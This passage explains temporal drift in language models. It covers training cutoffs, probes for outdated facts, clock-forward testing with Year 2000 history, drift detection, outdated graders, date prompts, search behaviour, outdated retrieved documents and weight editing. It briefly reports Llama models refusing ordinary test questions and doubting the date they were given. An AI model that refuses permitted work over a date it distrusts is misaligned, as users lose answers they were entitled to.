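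The earlier breaks are harder to interpret. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that these breaks reflect separate stages of training. But 13 of the models, from nine developers, have a break in February 2023, and nine developers probably didn't all end a stage in the same month. The questions may become harder at that point, or the developers may have used similar collections of web text.

The year implied by a model's choice of verb tense is another estimate of when its training data ends. Neither method gives one date that applies to every subject.

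### What models report about their own knowledge

Asking a model what it knows is easier but unreliable. Qian, Wang and colleagues studied this in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) because financial researchers often test models by having them "predict" past prices, which is meaningless if the model already knows the outcome.

The researchers used 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, share prices and interest-rate decisions. One question asked for the inflation rate in June 2023 and offered four values. To measure knowledge, they excluded numerical questions that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value, and they weighted interest-rate rises, cuts and holds equally. Guessing would then score about 27%.

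Another version of each question listed every value twice, once with a claim to know it and once as a guess. GPT-5 knew 76% of the facts by the first measure but claimed to know only 38%. For events within the period it knew, it correctly answered 75% of the questions whose answers it had denied knowing.

Llama-3.3-70B made the opposite mistake. Its accuracy on monthly economic figures fell to the level of guessing after mid-2021, but it still claimed knowledge of events up to early 2023. Its stated cutoff is December 2023, and the last break in its knowledge of the news is in September 2023, so its effective cutoffs for news and monthly economic figures are about two years apart.

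Telling GPT-5 to answer as of an earlier date did not remove its knowledge of the outcomes. With the instruction, it claimed prior knowledge of 1% of them instead of 39%, but its accuracy hardly changed.

### Five kinds of answer

To judge individual answers, Elbadry and colleagues looked at each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it produces each word. They compiled 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts covering heads of government, head coaches, chairpersons and owners. They took the dates of each tenure from a 27 April 2026 copy of Wikidata, a public database. The six models had between 2 and 9 billion weights and cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024.

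The researchers sorted the answers into five main states by comparing them with the record. The last column gives the number for Llama 2.

| State in the study | Did the fact change after the cutoff? | Model's answer | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | Correct | 279 |
| Anachronism | No | Someone who had left before the cutoff | 130 |
| Stale-recall | Yes | Someone who had left before the cutoff | 190 |
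| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | 165 |
| Confabulation | Yes | Nobody in the record | 864 |

Llama 2's answer that Toshiba owned Dynabook in 2020 is an anachronism. The study uses "stale-recall" more narrowly than usual, excluding "obsolete-current" answers.

A changed fact doesn't necessarily produce an outdated answer. Llama 2 named the holder at the cutoff in only 14% of these cases and confabulated in 71%. It also gave 1,611 wrong answers about facts that had not changed, so it had probably never learned many of the facts in the dataset.

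### A probe for changed facts

A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in the activations. If h is the list of activations at one layer and w is a list of learned weights, the probe calculates

score = w · h + b,

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, and b is a constant. The researchers took h at the first meaningful part of the model's answer. They trained the probe to give high scores when the correct holder on the question's date had taken office after the cutoff. They held back a fifth of the facts for testing, so the probe couldn't succeed there by memorising names.

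They measured the results by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen changed fact scores higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one, counting ties as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.83 for Gemma-2-9B to 0.95 for Llama 2 and averaged 0.89. Eleven methods based on uncertainty, correctness or answer length averaged between 0.49 and 0.57. A more complex classifier of activations, trained on the same labels, averaged 0.82. Much of the probe's advantage therefore comes from training on examples of changed facts.

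The other methods score low partly because the label they had to predict depends on whether the fact changed, not on whether the answer was wrong. A model can be just as unsure about an obscure company that has kept its owner as about one that was sold. Entropy may then correctly flag both answers as doubtful and still score poorly at detecting change.

The researchers also tested whether the probe was just another measure of uncertainty. When they removed ten directions related to uncertainty from the activations and retrained the probe, its AUROC changed by at most 0.007. Removing ten directions related to correctness changed it by less than 0.013. The probe therefore uses information that these other signals don't contain.

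A separate probe distinguished the study's stale-recall answers from confabulations with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. The lowest figure, for Qwen-2.5, is very uncertain because that model produced only 18 stale-recall answers in the dataset.

### The year in the question

A question about 2014 can't involve a change after a 2022 cutoff, but a question about 2025 can. A probe could therefore score well from the year in the question alone. When the researchers included questions from all years, AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.98.

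When training and testing both used only questions dated at least a year after the cutoff, AUROC fell by an average of 0.07, to between 0.83 and 0.95. The best-performing layer also changed in five of the six models.

Elbadry and colleagues say this eliminates the problem, but some of it probably remains. If people hold a post for four years on average and the chance of a change is constant, 31% of posts would have a new holder a year and a half after the cutoff, and 58% after three and a half years. The probe could therefore still use a question's year as a clue to whether the answer has expired. Testing it separately on questions from each year would remove that clue.

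### The same question in two models

The researchers' main evidence that the probe reads something inside the model comes from pairs of models with different cutoffs. For example, Josh Shapiro became governor of Pennsylvania in January 2023, after Llama 2's cutoff but before Mistral 7B's. For changes like this, they gave both models the same question and compared the scores from each model's own probe.

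The model with the earlier cutoff should get the higher score. The probability that it did was 0.998 in 618 comparisons between Llama 2 and Mistral, and at least 0.975 across all twelve pairs of models, even when the cutoffs were only three months apart.

Elbadry and colleagues conclude that the question itself can't explain the result, because both models received the same one. But the researchers trained a separate probe for each model, using different labels. Llama 2's probe learned to classify changes in early 2023 as new, while Mistral's learned to classify them as old. Two probes trained this way could classify the same question differently even if each used only its wording.

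The test may also have included facts used to train the probes. One pair involved 985 questions, although a fifth of the dataset is only about 700. A better test would use only new facts and compare the probe with a classifier given the question but not the activations. The paper's comparison includes no such classifier.

### What can the probe be reading?

A model can't contain information about an event that happened after its training data ended. The probe can only read what the model learned from data from before the change, so at best it is predicting which facts were likely to change.

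Elbadry and colleagues propose that the signal is "holder competition", meaning how much weight the model also gives to other names when it recalls an answer. To test this, they calculated the average difference in activations between outdated and correct answers about heads of government. Adding this difference while a model was producing an outdated answer made the outdated name less likely in all five models tested. The current holder's score rose or stayed about the same. This doesn't require training data from after the change of office, because a successor may already be well known. For example, Shapiro was running for governor when Llama 2's training data ended.

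Because the same intervention also made confabulated names less likely, the researchers interpret the signal as competition between names rather than a marker of outdated facts. However, they used a different direction from the probe's, so the experiment is only indirect evidence of what the probe detects.

Removing the direction changed none of 300 answers from Llama 2 and fewer than 10% of answers from three other models, so the models apparently don't rely on it when they answer. Larger models may have a similar weakness. Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026) found in *When Facts Change* that small models rarely detect a conflict between versions of a fact, while larger ones detect it but fail to act on their judgment that the fact can change.

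A simpler explanation is that the probe recognises kinds of facts that change often. In *MuLan*, Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to separate changeable facts, such as a footballer's club, from fixed ones, such as a birthplace. The probes were right roughly 75% to 90% of the time on kinds of facts absent from their training data, compared with 60% to 64% for a classifier given only the wording of the sentences.

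All the facts in the drift study can change, but probably at very different rates, since football clubs tend to replace coaches more often than companies change owners. A probe could therefore reach a high AUROC just by recognizing the kind of fact. In the earlier mixture of facts with average tenures of one year and twenty years, 86% of the first group and 10% of the second had expired after two years. A probe that could only tell these groups apart would have an AUROC of about 0.89, the same as the study's average. The tenures are invented, but the calculation shows why the researchers would need to report results separately for each kind of fact.

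The probe might also detect how recently the model was trained on a fact. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on six sets of facts in turn, with made-up names for the people in them. A linear probe distinguished names in the first set from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, including names not used to train the probe. After 30 more rounds of training on all the sets mixed together, accuracy fell to about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

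Initial training usually mixes text from different years, so this trace may be weak in ordinary models. It could be stronger in a model such as OLMo 2, whose developers used a newer collection of text in a later stage of training.

Errors in the assumed cutoffs complicate all these explanations. The drift study uses December 2023 for Llama-3.1-8B, but tests with the news questions found a break in the model's knowledge in March of that year. If someone new took over a post that summer, the study would label the fact as unchanged since the cutoff, even though the model might never have learned the new name.

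### Deciding when to search

A program could use the probe's score to decide which questions need a web search. Elbadry and colleagues say this gives comparable accuracy with fewer searches, but report no experiment testing this.

As a rough illustration, suppose 5% of a model's answers have expired, and the program searches whenever the score passes a threshold that catches 80% of the expired answers and 20% of the others. Those rates are plausible for an AUROC of about 0.88. The program would search for 23% of questions, and only about one search in six would concern an expired answer. But unchecked expired answers would fall from 5% to 1% of all answers.

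The study doesn't show that the probe would work this well in practice. It covers only four kinds of facts, all with a clear holder and exact dates, and it didn't test the probe on kinds of facts left out of its training. Prices, medical advice and laws change differently. The method also requires access to a model's activations, which companies that offer models only as an online service usually don't provide. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on the largest models.

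Training the probe also requires a current database to label which facts have changed. A program could look up the facts in that database directly, so the probe would be useful mainly for facts the database doesn't contain.

The labels used to train the probe also expire. If a question contains no date and the rest of the prompt stays the same, a model with fixed weights produces the same activations in 2028 as in 2026, so the probe gives the same score even if the fact has changed in between. The operator would have to retrain the probe on newer labels or lower the threshold for searching as the model ages.

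## Testing a model for temporal drift

A drift probe needs access to a model's activations, but anyone who can use a model can test it by changing the date it receives or asking it about events since its training. Engineers ran clock-forward tests, which change only the date, on ordinary software long before language models existed.

### What the tests found before 2000

The software engineer Martyn Thomas described the basic test in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017). Engineers set a system's date to 2001 to see what happened, then to 31 December 1999 to watch midnight pass, and then to other important dates. For personal computers, Government Executive's *Test Your Personal Computer For Year 2000 Compliance* (1997) recommended setting the clock to 23:58, switching the machine off for five minutes and checking the date after switching it on again. It also warned that date-sensitive passwords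 could all expire during the test and lock the machine.

In mid-1997 the car maker Chrysler shut down an assembly plant and set its clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system then let nobody in or out, and the clocks that recorded staff hours for the payroll stopped working. A year later, a Swedish nuclear plant tested the date 1 January 2000, and its computers shut down the reactor. In Hawaiian Electric's test, the system "just stopped working", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Early birds fix the bug*.

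*Beating the Millennium Bug* (Madden, 1999) describes another test, in which Électricité de France ran the computers of a new reactor, Civaux-2, past midnight on three dates and reported no faults. The company chose New Year's Eve; 8 September 1999, because some programs used rows of nines to mark the end of a file; and 28 February 2000, because the next day was a leap day.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Achieving Year 2000 Readiness* (1999) warned nuclear plants that many systems would keep running after the date change but produce wrong results, so engineers had to check a system's output as well as whether it ran. They also had to set connected equipment to the same date, and might need a simulator for a system that took its time from a radio signal. A badly planned test could introduce hidden faults.

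Some Year 2000 failures still occurred. At 4 am on 1 January 2000, the systems that report runway visibility at British airfields made a routine check with their master computer and shut down because the dates did not match. This happened even though Thomas himself had audited the air traffic service's Year 2000 programme. In late December 1999, card terminals in British shops began to reject valid cards because they checked dates four working days ahead. A test that started a few minutes before midnight on New Year's Eve could have missed that fault.

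Each Year 2000 test covered only the dates and functions that somebody had thought to try. HP's *Testing Your Code for Year 2000 Readiness* therefore told customers that testing could not replace studying the code. Nobody can study a language model's weights that way, so tests matter more for models.

### Changing only the date in a prompt

A model usually gets the current date from a line of text in the system prompt. In a clock-forward test, the tester changes that line to a later date and keeps everything else the same, including the weights, the question, any stored memory and tool results. Before the run, the tester writes down which answers should change.

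Suppose a prompt includes a notice that a parking permit costs €40 until 31 March 2027 and €45 from 1 April. These are the correct answers on the two days:

| Question | 31 March 2027 | 1 April 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| What does a permit cost today? | €40 | €45 |
| How many days are there until 30 April? | 30 | 29 |
| What did a permit cost on 15 March 2027? | €40 | €40 |
| What is 17 × 24? | 408 | 408 |
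| Who is the mayor today? | Needs a current source | Needs a current source |

The question about 15 March shows whether a model applies the newest price to every date. Writing down the expected answers first keeps the tester from explaining away each difference afterwards.

The comparison with ordinary software fails in the last row. Engineers who ran a payroll program in 1998 with a 2001 date could calculate the correct pay and compare it with the output, because the program already contained the rules it would use in 2001. A later date in a prompt gives a model no information about events between its training cutoff and that date, so the model can at best search or warn that its information may be out of date. A clock-forward test therefore shows whether a model uses a date correctly, but it can't measure how many of the model's learned facts are out of date.

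Tool results also have to match the date in the prompt. If the prompt says it is April 2027 but the newest search results are from December 2026, the model receives conflicting evidence, much as the runway systems did. A tester can avoid this by using recorded or simulated results, as in experiments that move an agent's clock past an appointment.

Models often fail to use a date even when they have the necessary knowledge. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) replaced years in questions with phrases such as "5 years ago". Llama 3.1 answered 26.3% of the questions correctly when given the year, but only 13.2% correctly in both forms. Other models lost 28% to 41% of their correct answers. All of them could do the subtraction, so arithmetic alone doesn't explain the loss.

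Tests can also change the date on a document. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page, one labelled as collected on the day of the question and the other as collected the next day. When they swapped the labels, the share of answers that matched the later version fell by 38 to 51 percentage points in five open models. The swap left the text of each version unchanged, and a collection date doesn't show when the content changed. Swaps between dates far from the day of the question had much smaller effects, as did swaps in two commercial models.

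### Answers that change for no good reason

Changing the date sometimes changes a model's answers to questions that have nothing to do with the date. *The Date You Didn't Set* tested six open models on 96 items from each of four standard test sets, which included arithmetic and programming. It ran every item under nine dates and kept the other settings fixed, so repeating a date reproduced every answer exactly. Between two dates, a median of 6.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. Moving the date by a single day switched 4.3%.

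Most of this was not visible in the scores, because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. On the programming tasks, for example, 20.5% of SmolLM3-3B's results differed between two dates on average, while its score moved by only 3.5 percentage points.

*Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with every date in a year. The gap between a model's best and worst dates reached 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on mathematics problems. These figures compare the extremes of a year, so two ordinary dates would usually differ less. No date was consistently better across models or subjects, so the differences look like noise. They may be larger in mathematics because the models write out their working, and one different word near the start can lead to a different solution.

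A tester who moves the date from 2026 to 2027 should therefore expect some of the arithmetic answers to change. Running several dates on each side of 1 April helps separate this noise from a real response to the date. The permit price should change at the same point in every series, whereas random changes can occur anywhere.

The noise also affects tests that aren't about dates. *The Date You Didn't Set* examined 11 evaluation programs and leaderboards and found that none fixed the date by default. If a model's software inserts the current date, a test repeated a month later uses a different prompt, even though the tester has changed nothing.

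### Testing on later events

To measure drift itself, a tester needs information from after the training data ends. In a time-split test, the tester trains a model on text up to a certain date and tests it on later text. In *Mind the Gap* (2021), Lazaridou and colleagues trained language models on news and scientific papers up to the end of 2017 and tested them on text from 2018 and 2019. The later text might have been harder to predict for reasons other than drift, so they compared these models with others whose training data included the test period.

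The models without recent data had 6% to 16% higher perplexity, depending on the collection of text, and the gap was wider for more recent test text. Making the model larger did not solve the problem, but continuing to train it on new text slowed the decline in performance.

Most users can't train a model, but they can ask a finished one about recent events. Piryani and colleagues note that most sets of time-related questions are fixed snapshots. RealTimeQA and FreshQA are updated periodically, but this takes a lot of work. PATQA is an attempt to automate such updates, and the 2026 dataset RecencyQA classifies questions by how the validity of their answers changes over time.

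In *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2025), Dai, Teehan and Ren generated questions from daily news and found that models' accuracy fell for events after their training cutoffs. Claude Opus 4.5's scores declined similarly on the news questions from Pęzik and colleagues.

When a question set is renewed each month, a model's score may fall because the model is older or because that month's news was more obscure. Time-split tests can separate these causes by using a newer model as a control. Testers can also ask the same questions repeatedly and update the answers, as Full Fact did with its 22 questions to chatbots in 2026. For an assistant that can search, running the set with and without search would show how much of any change comes from the model and how much from the sources it finds.

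### Detecting drift in a stream of predictions

Many models make a steady stream of predictions, such as whether each parcel will arrive on time, rather than answering questions. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela and colleagues studied how such models age by combining four kinds of model with 32 datasets from health care, transport, finance and weather. Quality declined over time in 91% of the 128 combinations. Some models declined gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly, so a replacement on a fixed schedule may come too late.

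A drift detector watches for such a decline. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama and colleagues published in 2004, works as follows:

1. When the right answer to a prediction becomes known, the program updates the error rate p over all n predictions so far.
2. It calculates the uncertainty of that rate, s = √(p(1 − p)/n).
3. It keeps the values of p and s from the point at which p + s was lowest, called p_min and s_min.
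4. It gives a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2 × s_min and starts to save recent examples.
5. It reports drift when p + s reaches p_min + 3 × s_min. The operator can then train a new model on the saved examples and restart the detector.

Suppose a parcel model has been wrong in 100 of its first 1,000 predictions. Then p is 0.10, s is about 0.0095, and the limit for drift is 0.10 + 3 × 0.0095, or about 0.128. If the error rate now jumps to 30%, the detector gives a warning after about 50 more predictions and reports drift after about 100.

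If the jump comes after 10,000 predictions instead, the detector needs about 300 more predictions to report drift, because the long good record dilutes the recent errors. The ADWIN detector avoids this by comparing older and newer parts of a window of recent results and dropping the older part when their averages differ too much. Both methods need the correct answers, which arrive within days for a parcel but can take years for a loan.

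An alarm also doesn't show what changed. Suppose the model is wrong about 5% of city parcels and 30% of rural ones. If rural parcels grow from 20% to 60% of the total, the overall error rate doubles from 10% to 20%, although the model is as accurate as before on each kind. Only the inputs have changed. If instead a road closes and the same parcels arrive late, the right answers have changed. Tracking the error rate separately for city and rural parcels can distinguish the two cases. A program that monitored only the mix of parcels would miss the closed road.

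The same distinction applies to a language model. After an election, users may ask more questions about politics, and the right answers to some questions will also change. A fixed set of questions keeps the inputs constant, so it can isolate the effect of the changed answers.

### A worked test

Suppose a company asks an assistant the same 200 questions in January and July, giving the current date each time. It scores each run against the answers that are correct on that day. In July, 14 answers that were right in January are wrong, and 4 that were wrong are right. The score has fallen by 10 correct answers, or 5 percentage points.

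The exact McNemar test estimates how easily chance could produce such a result. It ignores the 182 questions whose result stayed the same. If there were no overall tendency to get worse, each of the 18 changes would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. Let C(18, k) be the number of ways to choose k of the 18 changes. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4, in either direction, is

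p = 2 × [C(18,14) + C(18,15) + C(18,16) + C(18,17) + C(18,18)] / 2¹⁸

= 2 × (3,060 + 816 + 153 + 18 + 1) / 262,144 ≈ 0.031.

That is below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, but not by much. A split of 13 to 5 would give 0.096.

Asking the same questions twice makes the test more sensitive. If the company had used a different set of 200 questions each time, a fall in the score from 150 to 140 would give a p-value of about 0.26 in an ordinary comparison.

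The evidence for a decline is that most of the 18 changes were in the same direction. The number of changes alone would not be alarming, because at the 6.6% rate found in *The Date You Didn't Set*, about 13 of 200 answers would switch just because the prompt has a different date.

The test also assumes that the changes are independent, which is often false for facts. If five of the 14 new errors concern ministers who left office after the same election, they reflect one event. Counting them once leaves a split of 10 to 4 and a p-value of 0.18. A set of 200 questions about 200 unrelated facts is more informative than one with many questions about the same government.

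A small p also doesn't show whether the facts changed or the developer replaced the model. The company can check by scoring the January answers against the July key. If 11 of the 14 are wrong by the new key, those facts have changed. The other three would still be right, so the assistant must have answered those questions differently in July.

### Outdated answer keys and graders

A test can reward outdated knowledge if nobody updates its answer key. If the key dates from early 2025, it lists Francis as pope, and a newer model loses a point for answering Leo XIV. If 39% of the key's answers have expired after two years, as in the earlier example of posts held for four years on average, a model with perfect current knowledge would score about 61%, while one with perfect knowledge from the time the key was written would score 100%.

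If testers store the start and end date of each answer, they can produce the correct answer key for any day. Putting a date in the question, as in "Who was pope on 1 March 2025?", also keeps the key valid, but the question then tests whether the model remembers a past fact, not whether it knows the current one.

Many testers use another language model as a grader, and that model has a training cutoff too. If a grader whose training ended in 2024 relies on its own knowledge, it may mark "Leo XIV" wrong as the name of the current pope. Giving the grader an up-to-date answer key should help, but then errors in the key matter more.

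Shah and colleagues tested how graders handle a reference with gaps. They used internet technical standards, where newer documents often replace older ones. They wrote answers citing 48 replaced documents and asked four models to check them. The graders saw the titles, dates and summaries of both the old and new documents, and in some runs they also saw an entry from a record of replacements. With a correct record, the graders caught all or nearly all of the outdated citations.

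The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 outdated citations each model detected.

| Grader | Documents only | Documents and faulty record | Same record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
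| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

All the graders did worse with the faulty record than with no record, even though they still had both documents. The warning helped three of the graders catch most of what the faulty record had made them miss, but it also brought back false alarms. With the warning, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 documents that a newer document had updated but not replaced, compared with none without the warning. The experiment tested a faulty reference, so it doesn't measure how often a grader's own cutoff causes errors.

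To check the graders, the researchers also moved each question's as-of date to before the outdated citation was replaced, which made the same answer correct. In a pilot, one open model flagged almost every old citation regardless of the date. It would have looked excellent at finding outdated answers if the test had included only those.

### Dates that a model may doubt

A date far from a model's training data can affect more than how the model handles dates. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, two Llama models lost up to 36.5 percentage points of accuracy on some test sets when given certain dates in years such as 1963 and 3846. This was mostly because they refused to answer, often questioning the date. But 1 January 1970 and 1 January 2000, which a faulty clock might supply, had no more effect than ordinary dates. A tester therefore can't predict from the year alone whether a false date will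 cause trouble.

Gemini has also doubted dates that were correct, so a model's doubt in a clock-forward test isn't necessarily a flaw in the test. If a model's weights and the rest of its input stay the same, it will react to "1 April 2027" in a test today the same way it will on that day. If an application supplies only the date, a model that doubts the date in the test will probably doubt it in use. The test is misleading when real use would also supply newer documents that confirm the date. A tester can add invented documents dated to match, but the model may notice that these are false too.

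## Supplying the date, retrieving current sources and updating the model

Adding a line of text to the prompt is the cheapest way to fix outdated answers, and training a new model is the most expensive. Adding text doesn't change the weights, so the old facts remain in the model and can reappear whenever the added text doesn't cover them.

### A date in the prompt

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026) includes a version from 9 November with a slot for the current date and time. The prompt gives the end of May 2025 as the limit of the model's reliable knowledge. It instructs the model to answer as a well-informed person from May 2025 would when talking to someone from the current date.

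Anthropic also wrote some newer facts into the prompt, including that Donald Trump is president and that an American helpline for eating disorders has closed. According to Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, the model would otherwise deny that Trump was president, partly because it had learned about his false claim to have won in 2020. The date alone did not correct this, so Anthropic had to supply the fact. Companies that build their own programs on Claude have to write such notes themselves because, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to these prompts apply only to Anthropic's own apps.

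A date lets a model work out an age or a deadline, and it can bring out a newer fact that the model has learned but doesn't use by default. Hossain and colleagues also tried to detect such cases from the models' activations, but their detector did little better than chance. Putting the date before every question is simpler, but the model may still choose verb tenses as if it were an earlier year, and the date doesn't tell it what has happened since its training.

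A date in the prompt doesn't reliably stop a model from using knowledge of later events, which is a problem for tests that ask models to "predict" past events. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told three models to act as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. The models changed their answers accordingly for about 82.5% of direct questions, such as who was US president in 2022, and for about 70% of questions about words that had gained a new meaning, such as "TikTok".

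The success rate was only about 19% when the later event affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model with a 2018 cutoff should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will be held in 2020, because its training data predates the pandemic that delayed them to 2021. Two reasoning models did much better on these questions, at 48% to 72%.

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* that a model does better if it first restates its cutoff and recalls relevant facts with their dates. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on indirect questions from 51% to 66%, while telling it to think step by step lowered accuracy to 25%. The exact rates depend heavily on the questions. By the measure Gao and colleagues used, the same basic instruction worked for GPT-4o 57% of the time in the newer study and 14% in the original.

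### How a model decides to search

Search can supply facts from after the cutoff, but the model usually decides whether to search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 user prompts to four models. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web on 14% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 83%. Search raised the average factual accuracy of GPT's answers from 2.81 to 3.50 on a five-point scale, but Claude's fell slightly, from 3.41 to 3.29.

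The wording of a question affects whether a model searches. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, asked five commercial models 200 questions about news published after their training and 200 general-knowledge questions. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for at least 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the others. Their score for searching when necessary, on a scale from −1 to 1, was about 0.84 when a news question contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent", and 0.57 when it didn't. Mistral Small searched for only 20% of the news questions, but it correctly answered 38 of the 39 for which it searched.

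In Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), two Claude models ran searches on 92% and 95% of questions about the US midterm elections. The published example questions all mention 2026, so these rates may not apply to questions without a date.

Requests that don't mention the changed fact are harder. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested eight models on people who had died or left office since the models' cutoffs. For Tony Hoare, a computer scientist who died in March 2026, the direct question was whether he was alive, and the indirect request was for veteran British computer scientists who could write the foreword to a new book. The researchers kept an indirect request only if the model, without search, had named the person in all three attempts.

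With the developers' own search tools and high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 96.5% of the direct questions about deaths correctly but avoided recommending the dead person in only 69% of the indirect ones. GPT-5.4 scored 100% and 92%. The median gap between direct and indirect scores across models was 27.5 percentage points for deaths and 15 for people who had left office.

In a second setup that recorded every search, most failures involving deaths occurred because the model never ran a search that could have revealed the death. More reasoning helped mainly because it led models to search more. Telling the model to verify everything would probably help too, but it would add a lot of work, because the model would have to replace each person who fails the check and then check the replacement.

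Searching too much wastes time and money. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search also made models worse at declining questions that have no answer.

### When the source is out of date

If a source contradicts what a model has learned, the model may follow either. In one experiment, models kept to their memory 47% of the time, while in another they followed the supplied text 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that supplied text changes models' answers less readily for facts that change often than for facts that never change, so supplying current sources works less well for the facts most likely to be outdated.

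Following the source is a mistake when the source is outdated. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, studied this with 317 changes in official advice or rules: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. They asked each question without a document and kept those the model answered correctly. Then they added a short statement of the old advice, labelled with its year, and counted how often the model no longer gave the current answer.

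In medicine, this happened for 30% of the questions with Llama-3.1-8B and 37% with Qwen2.5-7B. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they had learned in training, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. The table shows the results in all four fields with that instruction and the document labelled "most current".

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
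|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

These rates partly measure instruction-following, because the prompt told the models to trust the document. Without the instruction or the label, the two smaller models abandoned between 15% and 44% of their correct answers, depending on the field.

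A model with greater knowledge was still misled by outdated documents. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without a document, but one outdated document changed 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. A smaller share changed in law (12 of 46) and in small samples from the other two fields.

In medicine, retrieving current documents corrected 97% to 100% of the answers that six open models had got wrong, and no correct answer became wrong. Whether retrieval helps or harms therefore depends largely on whether the document still applies.

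The researchers then tested whether dates help a model judge this. They took 50 changes for which official sources gave the day the old advice stopped applying. For each change, they gave each model the old document twice, once with a question date when the advice was valid and once with a date after it had expired, and had it choose between the old and new answers. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, each model chose the old answer while it was valid than after it had expired. A perfect result is 100.

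| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

With dates alone, the two large models switched correctly from the old answer to the new one in 6 and 7 of the 50 cases. When the prompt stated when the advice stopped applying, they switched correctly in 47 to 50 of the 50 cases.

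A guideline from 2015 may still apply in 2026, so a model given only those two dates can't tell whether it does unless it has also learned when the advice changed. Poor results with dates alone therefore don't show that the models can't reason about time. Once the prompt states when the guideline stops being valid, the model only has to compare two dates. Ahmed and colleagues found that some of the internal components involved also help the large models compare ordinary numbers.

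Favouring newer documents helped less. For each question, the researchers built a collection of one current and two outdated documents and ranked them with this formula:

score = 0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text mentions replacing earlier advice.

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest document to 1 for the newest. When the dates were correct, this ranking lowered the rate of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points in tests on law and medicine, but it still exceeded 50%. When the dates were wrong, the ranking never chose the current document. Filtering by period of validity, as in the Munich study of German law, avoids assuming that the newest document is the right one.

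### Editing one fact in the weights

Weight editing avoids adding text to every prompt by changing the model itself. Many methods treat part of a layer as a lookup table. A matrix of weights W turns a list of numbers k, which represents the subject, into a list v, which leads to the answer, so Wk = v. To produce a new list v* instead, the smallest change to the weights is

W′ = W + (v* − v)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

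Multiplying W′ by k gives v + (v* − v), which is v*. For another subject, represented by m, the output changes by (v* − v) × (kᵀm)/(kᵀk). This change is close to zero when k and m are nearly orthogonal, so the edit has little effect on most other subjects. Methods such as MEMIT use more elaborate versions of this calculation.

Editing one fact in a model can leave related facts out of date. Suppose someone edits a model to change the governor of Pennsylvania from Tom Wolf to Josh Shapiro. The edit applies to the numbers that represent Pennsylvania inside the model. The question "What office does Josh Shapiro hold?" starts from the numbers that represent Shapiro, so the model may still answer with his previous post, attorney general.

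Researchers call the effects on related facts ripple effects. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) gives the example of an athlete who changes teams. Facts that depend on the team should change, but the athlete's nationality should not. *SUIT* (2025) tested three editing methods on 100 single edits, with these results:

| What the test checks | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
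|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences of the new fact | 19% | 21% | 26% |
| Questions that start from the edited fact, such as where the governor was born | 26% | 48% | 50% |
| Questions that lead to the edited fact, such as who governs the state Pittsburgh is in | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The same question with another name for the subject | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| Other facts about the subject that should stay the same | 22% | 60% | 50% |

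Models edited with the newer methods apply a new fact when its subject is called by another name, but they miss most of the fact's logical consequences, and the edits wrongly change many other facts. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that putting the new fact in the prompt works better for related questions than editing the weights. Editing also requires knowing which facts have changed.

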